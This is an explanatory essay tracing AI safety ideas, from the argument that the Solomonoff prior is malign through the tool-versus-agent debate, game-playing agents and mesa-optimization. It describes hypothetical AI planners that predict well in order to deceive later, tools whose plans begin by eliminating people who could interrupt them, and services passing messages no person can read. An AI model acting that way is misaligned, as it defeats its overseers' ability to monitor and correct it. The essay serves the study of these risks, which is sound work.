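*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later statement of the argument, reduces it to the claims that many programs will contain agents with preferences, that these agents will try to influence the prior, and that they will succeed. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* disputes the last claim in detail. It argues that the agents can't observe what their universe outputs, because the rules for output are separate from the laws that govern everything they can see. In its example, 80 unknown instructions with three possible settings each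 leave 3⁸⁰ combinations, and no experiment could favor one over another, so the agents would have to guess, however clever they are.

Christiano answered in the comments by retelling his argument as a story about our own descendants. They discover that a tiny computing machine could generate their physics, and suspect that someone is using it to make predictions. They devote a tiny fraction of their resources to sending messages through every output channel they can think of, such as unprecedented high-energy experiments, star-sized patterns of matter and vast numbers of cameras. They never find out whether any of it works. He argued that guesses are enough, because a rule for reading data from one ordinary camera on Earth is also arbitrary, and a civilization that is trying to be read can make itself easier to find and cover many rules at once. He added that even if such a civilization had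 only a 1% chance of trying this, the penalty to its program would be just 7 bits.

The critic seems right that the inhabitants would be working blind. But Christiano's argument requires only that their deliberate signals be easier to specify than a camera that somebody installed without thinking about it. That is a much weaker requirement than knowing the output rule. Whether they would meet it is a matter of judgment, since nobody can run the universal prior to check.

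The argument describes planning that is hidden even from AIXI. The formula contains one planner with a known goal, which is to collect reward. Christiano argued that the programs the formula uses could contain other planners, with goals that nobody gave them. Judging programs by their length and past predictions doesn't exclude these planners, because a program that predicts well now so that it can deceive later gets the same weight as an honest one of equal length. The danger depends on how complex the programs can be. The bit-predictors that Veness and colleagues used are almost certainly too simple to contain any reasoner, let alone a civilization.

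### MIRI's case for steps people understand

Researchers at MIRI saw AIXI's omissions as a defect, and much of the institute's technical work in the 2010s tried to repair it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2018) compares AIXI to a video game player, who stands outside the game and acts on it only through the controls. A real machine is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and the world can damage its hardware. AIXI considers only computable environments and isn't computable itself, so none of its models of the world can describe AIXI exactly.

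In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and several colleagues had already worked on the missing element of time by asking what a reasoner should believe about a calculation it hasn't finished. Standard probability theory is little help, because it requires certainty about every mathematical truth from the start. Their algorithm treats beliefs as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical claim pays one dollar if the claim is true. It sets the prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For a far-off digit of π, the algorithm learns to price each of the ten possibilities at about ten cents, then moves the correct digit's price toward a dollar once it has had time to compute the digit.

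Deliberation takes time in this theory, and beliefs can be reasonable before it ends. This answers one of the main complaints against AIXI, although the algorithm is far too slow to use. But its intermediate products are prices set by traders, which are arbitrary programs. Anyone who wanted to know why a price had moved would have to look inside those programs.

MIRI's researchers saw opaque AI designs as a danger and wanted to avoid them. In 2018 Nate Soares, then the institute's director, included among its new research directions a search for foundations of optimization that would be transparent from the outset, as an alternative to the usual methods of training neural networks. MIRI used AIXI and its relatives to find out what good reasoning is, hoping to build systems later whose workings people understood. So the opacity in the picture of the hidden planner didn't come from MIRI's ideal.

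In a 2017 online discussion of MIRI's research, Christiano argued that its approach, like his own, requires breaking thinking down into smaller steps. As he described it, MIRI's steps would be operations that programmers can specify exactly and run on a chip, such as making one logical deduction, adjusting the probability of one hypothesis, or working one step back from a goal. In amplification, they would be steps that a person can carry out. He considered this the easier problem, because people can do more in a single step than transistors can, and nobody has to settle every response in advance. He also claimed that a solution to MIRI's problem would solve his.

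Another participant doubted that. A solution on MIRI's side might be an instruction to approximate an exhaustive search for whatever scores highest on your utility function, which a human worker couldn't follow because people don't have utility functions they can consult. This seems a fair objection to Christiano's stronger claim, and it shows how different two kinds of readable step can be. One is mathematics that designers understand before the machine runs. The other is work that a person can do and explain to someone else, even if no one has a theory of how the person does it.

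The same participant argued that MIRI's approach might at least draw mainstream research away from opaque designs. It is hard for safe systems to compete with such designs, since nobody can safely copy a computation they don't understand. A third participant thought both approaches were very unlikely to redirect research this way, and expected that making systems safe would continue to reduce their performance a great deal.

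## Why did the debate over tool AI end with a planner inside the tool?

In a long critique of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) in May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why an advanced AI should act in the world at all. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent calculates which action is best and carries it out, while a tool makes the same calculation and shows the result to its user. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

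### A planner with a display

Karnofsky had worked on the idea the year before, in a phone call and several weeks of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued the institute's work. In the emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky sketched a program with these steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data.
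3. Score each outcome and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

An agent would differ from Karnofsky's tool only in the last step, when it acts. The earlier steps are much like those of the planner that chose the van's route, so Karnofsky had put a planner inside the tool before Yudkowsky answered him. Karnofsky suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering several actions and scoring each one. He thought this helped his case, because if the scoring is a separate step in the code, programmers can leave out the instruction to act.

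The display would show the chosen action, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky wrote that it would allow "transparent views into the AGI's reasoning and predictions". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. The program might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but users needn't fear deliberate deception, because no part of the program scores the display by how it affects them. Karnofsky contrasted this program with the oracles in the institute's discussions, which he described as agents trapped in a box.

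For the van, such a display might list all three loops with their average times. Unlike a chain of thought, this summary would come after the program had finished comparing routes.

Tallinn objected that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a short "master" program that queries it for what to do and then does it. He imagined one that keeps querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to take over the world. Tallinn also wrote that almost every AI system has parts that maximize something, and he suspected that the tool's prediction step would need a full oracle inside it. Karnofsky imagined that people would work out how humans make predictions and run the same method on better hardware with more data.

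### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, made four points:

- A safe tool would take much the same work as a safe agent. Both need a model of the world and a way to find the user within it.
- A tool has hidden dangers, which show up when someone tries to replace "describe the consequences to the user" with mathematics.
- Tool AI was not such an obvious idea that the institute was negligent in not discussing it. The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't settled on it, and plenty of software acts without asking, such as the program that adjusts a car's fuel mix.
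- The world needs full-time specialists who can judge which AI designs are safer.

The points about negligence and specialists mainly defend the institute. Yudkowsky argues that a useful tool would need formidable abilities in his discussion of the hidden dangers, starting from Karnofsky's instruction to try every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a general planner would face far more options. It would have to take shortcuts, so its answer would depend on which plans the shortcuts make easy to find, as well as on what the user asked for.

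Yudkowsky illustrated this with Rubik's Cube. A solution is easy to score by counting its moves. Yet by his account, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in at most 20. They did it by working out the puzzle's structure and writing code that searches in a way no human brain can. He concluded that an oracle able to beat humanity's best solutions must be "capable of doing original computer science research and writing its own code."

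He also doubted that the display would help much. If Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted.

Designers might respond by making the system prefer plans that people can understand, but then it would be choosing its explanations for their effect on the user. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that death is certain and near, because it predicts that the patient will commit suicide on reading this, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

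In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise by applying it to AIXI. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form by a fixed procedure, and answer questions about its effects. People would carry out the policy only if it looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that a simple printing procedure would give people nothing they could interpret, because AIXI's plans are bare outputs and the programs it uses to predict the world might describe atoms, cellular automata or anything else.

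This is a good answer about AIXI, but Karnofsky used AIXI only to make the discussion precise. He replied that software developers routinely build interfaces for programs that don't think as people do. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's prize competition, a blend of 107 algorithms, and said it would be hard to work out why the blend recommended a particular movie. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good tools for understanding it. Neither cited evidence from the developers.

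In 2012 Yudkowsky, one of the main critics of tool AI, thought it conceivable that someone could build a superhuman oracle with thoughts people can interpret, though he expected it to be hard. He regarded readable thought as an important safety measure. His plans for a safe AI included keeping parts of it understandable to its programmers, preferring algorithms with reasons people can follow, and slowing the system down so that the programmers could monitor it. He guessed that these measures might be 30% of the total trouble, and possibly the point on which his plans would fail. He said he had never heard another AGI project express such plans.

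### Bostrom on searches that plan

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) made the argument more general. Ordinary software is fairly safe partly because programmers understand the task and write out how to do it. A superintelligent tool would instead search for solutions that its makers hadn't thought of. Bostrom saw two places where this could go wrong.

One problem is that the solution may meet the user's formal criterion in a way the user never intended. In one of Bostrom's examples, an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without a capacitor, a component that seemed indispensable. The winning circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which it then amplified. The search worked by trial and selection, with no model of radios or people, so an unintended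 solution doesn't require an agent inside the search.

Trouble could also come from the way the software runs its search. A sophisticated program might plan which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. If it looks for the plan most likely to succeed, it may find one that begins with getting more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Bostrom thought the software would find such plans once it was capable enough, and that carrying one out could be catastrophic.

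Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent deliberately than to let one emerge from a powerful search. If designers kept the agent's values separate from its beliefs, there would be "a known place where we could inspect its final values". Elsewhere in the book he noted that some neural networks are opaque and suggested that this could be a reason to avoid them. His case against tools was therefore partly a case for transparency, though people would inspect the planner's values rather than a written account of its reasoning.

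### From good plans to an inner agent

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were right that a strong planner needs a clever search, since trying every option is hopeless. It is less clear that the search must include original research. A later commenter, Eli, called that claim the crux of Yudkowsky's argument and asked whether it was true. For a single problem, people can do the research themselves and build the resulting algorithm into a tool, as they did with the cube. The claim is much more plausible for a tool that answers every kind of question, including those for which nobody has an algorithm. Karnofsky had proposed a tool of roughly that breadth, so the objection applies to his proposal, but it has little bearing on narrower tools.

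Even if a system can do research, it doesn't follow that it contains an agent with aims in the world. A search manager can only plan with the options it is able to consider. If its only choice is which branch of a tree to expand next, it can't choose to buy more computers, however well it picks branches. Bostrom's scenario requires a manager that models its own hardware and operators, considers actions that affect them, and can carry those actions out. A system that runs its own experiments over the internet might meet all three conditions. Karnofsky's program would work from fixed data and produce only a report, though that report could still recommend something terrible.

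Having goals is different from running without supervision. *Superintelligence 15*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes a hypothetical AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes good science books on its own, without particularly trying to bring about any outcome. Such a system acts with little oversight but lacks the goal-directedness that worried Bostrom.

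One reader of Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* summed up the institute's position as "any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent." Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that this summary was wrong. The reply's argument was that a badly designed tool would go wrong in much the same way as a badly designed agent, because the mathematics would be wrong in both, though it didn't completely rule out that tools might be safer.

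Even if a tool contained a planner, people might still be able to read its reasoning. A member of the reading group gave the example of a constraint solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of conditions, such as a timetable with no clashes. He could pause one mid-search, examine its state and predict exactly what it would do next, though he could hardly predict the final result. He thought only opaque searches, such as those using neural networks, could generate agents internally.

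The solver, like a traditional chess program, is a search that people can inspect. His claim about inner agents is harder to accept, because someone can know a program's next step without understanding what the whole computation does. AIXI's formula fits on one line, but Christiano argued that the programs it considers could contain planners of their own.

Deep Blue's tree is so large that it's hard to use as an explanation. A neural network adds another difficulty because the numbers inside it may not match any human concept. A planner could avoid both difficulties by working in a modest number of steps, each in terms people understand. Factored cognition later relied on the hope that such steps would be enough to solve hard problems.

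### Why people might build agents anyway

Even if a pure tool is possible, people may still turn it into an agent. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post said that he routinely writes a program to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool might recommend this itself. He reasoned that the best plan uses the available resources well, and the tool is one of its owner's most useful resources, so for almost any goal a very good plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

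The essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process speeds up when only one part of it gets faster. If people account for a share h of the time a decision takes, speeding up the machine can make the process at most 1/h times faster. When human approval takes half the time of a stock trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm only doubles the speed. In chess contests between teams of people and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, the human players caused more of the losses, sometimes by clicking the wrong move.

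Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source. But his list of useful actions includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others, which involves no action in the outside world. This part of the argument shows that a tool benefits from making choices within its own computation, but it doesn't show that the tool needs to act outside it.

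The economic argument has held up better, and AI companies now sell many systems that act for their users. It has less bearing on whether people can read those systems' reasoning, since an agent can write out its reasoning before it acts, and a tool that only answers questions can do so without showing any. Having a person read every step before the next one begins would slow an agent down, but checking a sample afterwards, or having another program read the text, causes much less delay.

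The main dissent came in 2019 from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and some develop new services. AI research could speed up greatly this way without any system rewriting itself. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report remarked that writing on AI safety had become less readable and public-facing since Bostrom's book, which may have limited the audience for Drexler's alternative.

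His proposal answers much of Yudkowsky's argument about research. One service can suggest an algorithm, another can write the code and a third can test it, and none of them needs a long-term goal. The proposal also avoids part of Branwen's objection, because it lets services act. A program that drives a van to the clinic acts in the world, but its task ends when it arrives.

Drexler accepted that the algorithms inside the services might be opaque. He argued that people could still control what information each service received, what task it learned and what it passed on to the others. An overseer would look for danger mostly in the messages between services, which designers could keep in a form that people understand. But competition might weaken this safeguard too. If services perform better when developers train them together, developers will be tempted to let the services exchange messages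 that no person can read.

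## What did the game-playing agents of the 2010s add to the picture?

Most of the machines in the tool-AI debate were either fairly simple, like Google Maps, or imaginary. While the debate went on, DeepMind and OpenAI built agents that learned to play games, some better than any person. The best known were DQN, AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. All six learned at least partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn more. Their success made it easy to picture advanced AI as something that plans without words, but the agents that planned did so in different parts of their systems, and some may not have planned at all.

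### Atari games from the screen

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained neural networks to play seven Atari video games from little more than the screen, the score and a list of possible actions. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the last four frames as input and outputs one number for each possible action (4 to 18, depending on the game). Each number estimates the future reward from taking that action and playing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.

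Training improves each estimate by comparing it with what happens next. Suppose an action earns 1 point, the highest estimate on the following screen is 5, and the discount is 0.9 per step. The algorithm then moves the first estimate toward 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. After ten million frames, DQN outperformed all previous methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

DQN searches in a weak sense, since it scores the available actions and compares them. But it has at most 18 actions to compare, and it never works out what any of them would lead to. Mnih and colleagues call the method "model-free" because it builds no model of how the game works. An observer could read the scores and learn that DQN scored moving left above moving right, but the reasons were somewhere in the network's weights. DQN is much like the Pong program in Arbital's entry, and Pong was one of the seven games DQN played.

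### One move by AlphaZero

Go requires more looking ahead. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 combined two neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Veness and colleagues had used to approximate AIXI. One network suggested moves, having first learned to predict those of human experts, and the other estimated who would win. The programmers wrote the search itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which replaced both networks with a single one that learned only from games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) extended the method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess, under the name AlphaZero.

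When AlphaZero has to move, its network looks at the board and returns a probability for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then runs hundreds of simulations. At every position in a simulation, it picks the move with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average estimate from earlier simulations that went through move a, or zero if there were none. P(a) is the probability the network gave the move before any search, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves the network rates highly, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often.

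Suppose there are only two moves, A and B, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and c is 1. The first four simulations all went through A and averaged 0.30. The scores are now:

- A: 0.30 + 0.7 × √4 ÷ 5 = 0.58
- B: 0 + 0.3 × √4 ÷ 1 = 0.60

The fifth simulation therefore tries B. It keeps choosing moves for both players by the same rule until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network rates that position, and the program includes the rating in the averages for the moves that led there. If the rating is 0.5 from our player's side, B's score rises to about 0.84 against 0.61 for A, so the search tries B again. If it is −0.4, B's score falls to about −0.06 and the search goes back to A.

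Suppose that after 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used in training, move A has 200 visits and move B has 600. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits, which is B. In training, it picks moves in proportion to their visits, so it plays B three times in four. In both cases, the search has shifted the choice from A, the network's first guess, toward B.

The search result then becomes a lesson for the network. Training reduces

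loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + a penalty on large weights,

where z is the final result of the game, p(a) is the network's probability for a move and π(a) is that move's share of the visits. If the network had estimated 0.3 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The second is 0.99 for the network's original guess of 0.7 and 0.3, and would fall to 0.56 if the network learned to give 0.25 and 0.75. The network thus learns to guess at a glance what the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from better guesses and produces better lessons.

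People could read much of this. The tree consists of ordinary positions and legal moves, because the programmers supplied the exact rules of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues printed the line of play that AlphaZero favored after each of 12 popular chess openings. But in matches the program had a minute per move and searched 80,000 positions a second, which is almost five million positions per move, far too many for anyone to check. The network's ratings also come without explanations.

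### Planning without the rules

MuZero kept tree search but ran it on learned internal states instead of board positions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with three learned functions. The first turns the current screen or board into a list of numbers, the second predicts how those numbers change after each action, and the third uses them to estimate the best moves and the likely result. Training optimized only for accurate predictions of moves, results and rewards. The numbers didn't have to match anything in the game, and an internal state has, in the paper's words, "no semantics of environment state attached to it."

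An observer could still see which moves MuZero's search had tried and how often. A chess player could replay those moves on a real board, though perhaps not all of them, because MuZero checks whether a move is legal only at the first step and can search past checkmate. But observers could no longer read the program's internal representations of the positions it was comparing. Interpreting these representations has since become a research topic, as in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024).

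MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules. It also outperformed the best earlier model-free program on 42 of 57 Atari games. But looking further ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

### Networks that act at once

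OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used no search tree. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five was trained to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Five copies of one network control the team's heroes. Every fourth frame, each copy takes in about 16,000 values that describe the game, updates its memory and draws an action from a list of thousands. A match takes about 20,000 such steps. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions 2–0, and afterwards it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

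The same year, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar had reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked players at StarCraft II, a game of economics and combat. Its network also goes directly from observations to an action. During training, the developers sometimes gave it a summary of a human strategy, such as the order of constructing buildings. A player could read such a summary, but it was an instruction to the network, not a record of its thinking, and the versions that earned the rating played without one.

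In both systems, an observer could read little besides the probabilities of the possible actions. Berner and colleagues wanted to study strategic planning, but their design has no component for it, so the network would have had to learn to do any planning internally. OpenAI Five also acted seven or eight times a second, which left little time for written thoughts.

### How well the agents fitted the theory

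These agents would have looked familiar to a reader of Omohundro or Hutter. Developers gave each one a fixed numerical objective. AlphaZero's search looks for the best expected result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. This is close to the textbook definition of an expected-utility maximizer. MuZero divides its work into learning a model and planning with it, as Veness and colleagues had done with AIXI. None of the agents used language, and several beat the strongest human players. Anyone who already thought that an advanced AI wouldn't need to reason in words could now point to working examples.

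Risk writers quickly drew conclusions from these agents. *MIRI's November 2017 Newsletter* lists responses to AlphaGo Zero by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano. Christiano saw its training loop as a model for amplification. Yudkowsky's response, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, appeared on October 20, a day after the AlphaGo Zero paper. In 2008 he and Hanson had argued about "foom", the idea that one AI project might suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected progress to depend on large stores of specialized knowledge. Yudkowsky now wrote, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and pointed out that centuries of human Go knowledge had been "entirely discarded by AlphaGo Zero with a subsequent performance improvement."

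People had passed on much of that knowledge in words, so one could easily conclude that reasoning in words is a human crutch. Yudkowsky didn't draw that conclusion in the post. He argued about the speed of progress and the value of a simple design, and mentioned neither readability nor written reasoning. So there is direct evidence that he reasoned from game-playing agents, but the idea that they made written reasoning look unnecessary is a plausible inference.

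Yudkowsky's summary also leaves out AlphaGo Zero's search, which people had written and could inspect. He described the older AlphaGo as two networks feeding a search, and AlphaGo Zero as "one neural net that selects moves", but AlphaGo Zero still searched before every move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the network at 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with the search. On their scale, a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning, so the full program would almost never lose to its own network. The network alone was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo of 2015.

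Hanson replied that one capable system built mainly around one simple tool is little evidence about how complex a broadly capable system must be. His point seems right, and it also applies to language. Go players can find excellent moves without words, but this doesn't show that a machine could do science or run a company without them.

### What the games made easy

Unlike most problems, the games had exact rules and allowed almost unlimited practice. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, and the rules were enough to determine every result. MuZero could learn without being given the rules, but it still needed 20 billion frames of Atari. Nobody can test a new law or run a drug trial that many times, and it may take years to find out whether the law or the drug worked.

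Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play". He considered the objection that the real world is full of facts that people have gathered over centuries and that a machine couldn't absorb quickly. He thought anyone who relied on this objection should write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it. Language models later absorbed a great deal of this knowledge by learning from text that people had written. This supports his doubt about the assumption, but language models are quite unlike AlphaGo Zero.

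Human knowledge was hard to replace even for some game-playing agents. AlphaStar, which played StarCraft, started by imitating recorded human games, and this alone put it above 84% of players. When Vinyals and colleagues removed the human data in stages in a simplified experiment, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 149. StarCraft has so many possible actions that a program practicing from scratch is very unlikely to stumble on a strategy that takes thousands of correct steps. AlphaGo Zero's success without human examples was therefore partly due to the nature of Go.

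None of the six agents clearly had a single learned process that fit all three of the selection, location and opacity claims. DQN was opaque but didn't look ahead. AlphaZero and MuZero compared many futures internally, but they did so with a search that programmers had written. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar may have learned to plan, but their results alone couldn't establish that they had.

In one experiment, Schrittwieser and colleagues had the trained MuZero program choose its Atari moves from the network's first guess, without search, and it still played well. They took this as a sign that the network had learned "to internalise the benefits of search." The network might have learned to search internally, or it might simply have learned which moves the search usually chose. Game scores can't show which happened, so finding out would require experiments on the network itself.

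## How did the search come to be placed inside trained networks?

In June 2019, five months before DeepMind published MuZero, Hubinger and colleagues set out what it would mean for training to produce a network that searches on its own. Christiano had already raised this worry when he argued that the programs in AIXI's mixture could contain planners, and Arbital had a short entry on "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word "daemon" because they thought it made the process sound too human, and they defined the idea so that it applied to ordinary neural networks.

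Training is already a search, in which an algorithm, usually some form of *gradient descent*, makes many small changes to a network's numbers, each in a direction that improves the network's score. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the *base optimizer* and the score the *base objective*. The finished network may be just a collection of habits that score well. But if it searches for outputs that do well by some standard of its own, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and that standard is its *mesa-objective*. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer that produced it.

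Developers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door it meets in training is red. An agent that looks for doors will earn the same reward as one that looks for red things. The two behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective *inner alignment*. *Outer alignment* is the more familiar task of choosing a base objective that captures what the developers want.

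### Judging an optimizer by its insides

Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer must search internally and explicitly represent the objective it uses to choose among options. A network that compares van routes would contain a score for time on the road, while one that had memorized the best routes would not. The definition also excludes Shah's twitching robot, which maximizes a utility function that someone else made up for it but contains none of its own.

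Hubinger explained this choice in a February 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a definition based on behavior might be easier to work with, since training selects mostly on behavior and researchers know little about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed with both points. But the door-seeker and the red-seeker behave identically in training, so behavior can't determine which one a developer will get. That depends on what kinds of network the training method tends to produce, such as simple ones, and to reason about that you need to know what an optimizer looks like inside.

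Tom Everitt, a DeepMind researcher who studies how incentives arise in AI systems, doubted that a system's internal workings mattered so much. He drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to treat something as an agent when doing so helps predict its behavior. A tree acts as if it were trying to soak up sunlight, and DQN acts as if it were trying to raise the game score, whether or not either one searches. Everitt added that an objective inferred from behavior may still predict behavior well in new situations, while a real internal objective may not, because a planner with a faulty model of its surroundings can fail to get what it is looking for. One of the paper's authors replied that knowing the mechanism at least helps you predict where such failures will occur. He was also unsure whether DQN should count as a non-optimizer, because it picks the action with the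 highest score.

Richard Ngo raised the separate difficulty that it isn't obvious what "internal search" means for a network shaped by gradient descent. In a chess program, a programmer can point to the list of candidate moves and the code that scores them, but a network's numbers may not divide into such distinct parts. Hubinger accepted on AXRP that a single neuron can help represent several concepts and that an objective might be spread over many neurons, though he hoped researchers would still learn to find the objective.

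Everitt's objection seems the stronger one for safety. Later critics described a small network that plays a game of keys and chests and learns to walk to the nearest key without any explicit search. It can pursue the wrong thing in a new situation, just as the red-seeker can. Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they wrote that they were assuming search gives a system coherent objectives, and that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

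### Why training might favor a searcher

Their main argument concerns variety. They measure optimization in bits, as Yudkowsky did, and ask whether training or the finished network should supply them. Let P be the bits that training can supply, N the number of different situations the network will face, and x the bits of search the network does for itself each time. Building a network able to do that much search costs f(x) bits of training. The best amount of search is then

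x* = arg max (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x.

The formula divides by N because training has to spread its remaining effort over every situation, while the network can apply all of its own effort to the situation it currently faces. Suppose P = 1,000, f(x) = 10x, and the network can do at most 20 bits of search. With 5 situations, a network that does no search gets 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 bits for each, and one that does all 20 bits of search gets (1,000 − 200) ÷ 5 + 20 = 180. With 100 situations, the network that searches does better, with 28 bits for each compared with 10.

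Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. Networks are useful largely because what they learn in one situation carries over to others. Where it does, habits are much easier to learn than the formula implies.

The second argument is about compression. A list of every turn through a long maze takes up a lot of space, but a general method for finding paths is short and works in any maze. Training tends to favor simple networks, so it might produce the general method even if the network is trained on only one maze. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes this, arguing that search takes computation and memory the network could have used to run a better policy, and that gradient descent's bias toward short descriptions is far too weak to make up for that. When Filan asked how simple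 a search would be when written in a network's weights, Hubinger said he didn't know. He guessed that it wouldn't be very hard to encode, but he had no strong results to support this.

Gradient descent may also be unable to produce a search algorithm, because it improves a network by small steps. Hubinger and colleagues thought a large part of the algorithm might have to be in place before it raised the network's score at all.

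Search also takes time, so a network that must answer quickly will do better with ready-made habits. Hubinger therefore expected mesa-optimizers to become more likely as models got more computation at run time. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an online version of this part of the paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, adds that memory helps too, because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them has far longer to finish a computation. Its example is a recurrent network, which passes internal numbers from one time step to the next. A language model that rereads its own working can do much the same with words, so the argument applies equally to hidden search and to search in written reasoning.

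### Habits that search left behind

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that most networks were probably collections of finely tuned habits, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. Hubinger made the same guess about OpenAI Five in 2021. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares such networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster picks the move by instinct, without working through a tree of possibilities, but years of working through such trees have shaped that instinct.

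Beren Millidge named the two kinds of system in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture. *Direct optimization* works out an answer afresh for each situation, as tree search does. *Amortized optimization* learns a mapping from situations to good answers and applies it. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over many later uses that each take little. The dispatcher who compares three loops every morning is a direct optimizer, while a driver who has seen thousands of good routes and picks one at a glance is an amortized one.

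Direct optimization is very nearly what the 2019 paper means by an optimizer. Millidge added a fuller account of the alternative, amortized optimization. He argued that a direct optimizer with enough computing time can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, whereas an amortized one is limited by how well it generalizes from its training data. He took Yudkowsky to be warning about a direct optimizer of unlimited power, and noted that almost all of modern machine learning is amortized. He expected advanced AI to combine the two but lean toward the amortized kind, though he was very unsure.

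On this account, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that forms inside an amortized one because some problems are best solved by working out the answer directly. Millidge thought that the networks of the time made this hard, because each pass through them has a fixed length and no loops, while tree search needs repetition and branching. Other researchers replied that nobody really knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires.

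### From a wrong objective to deception

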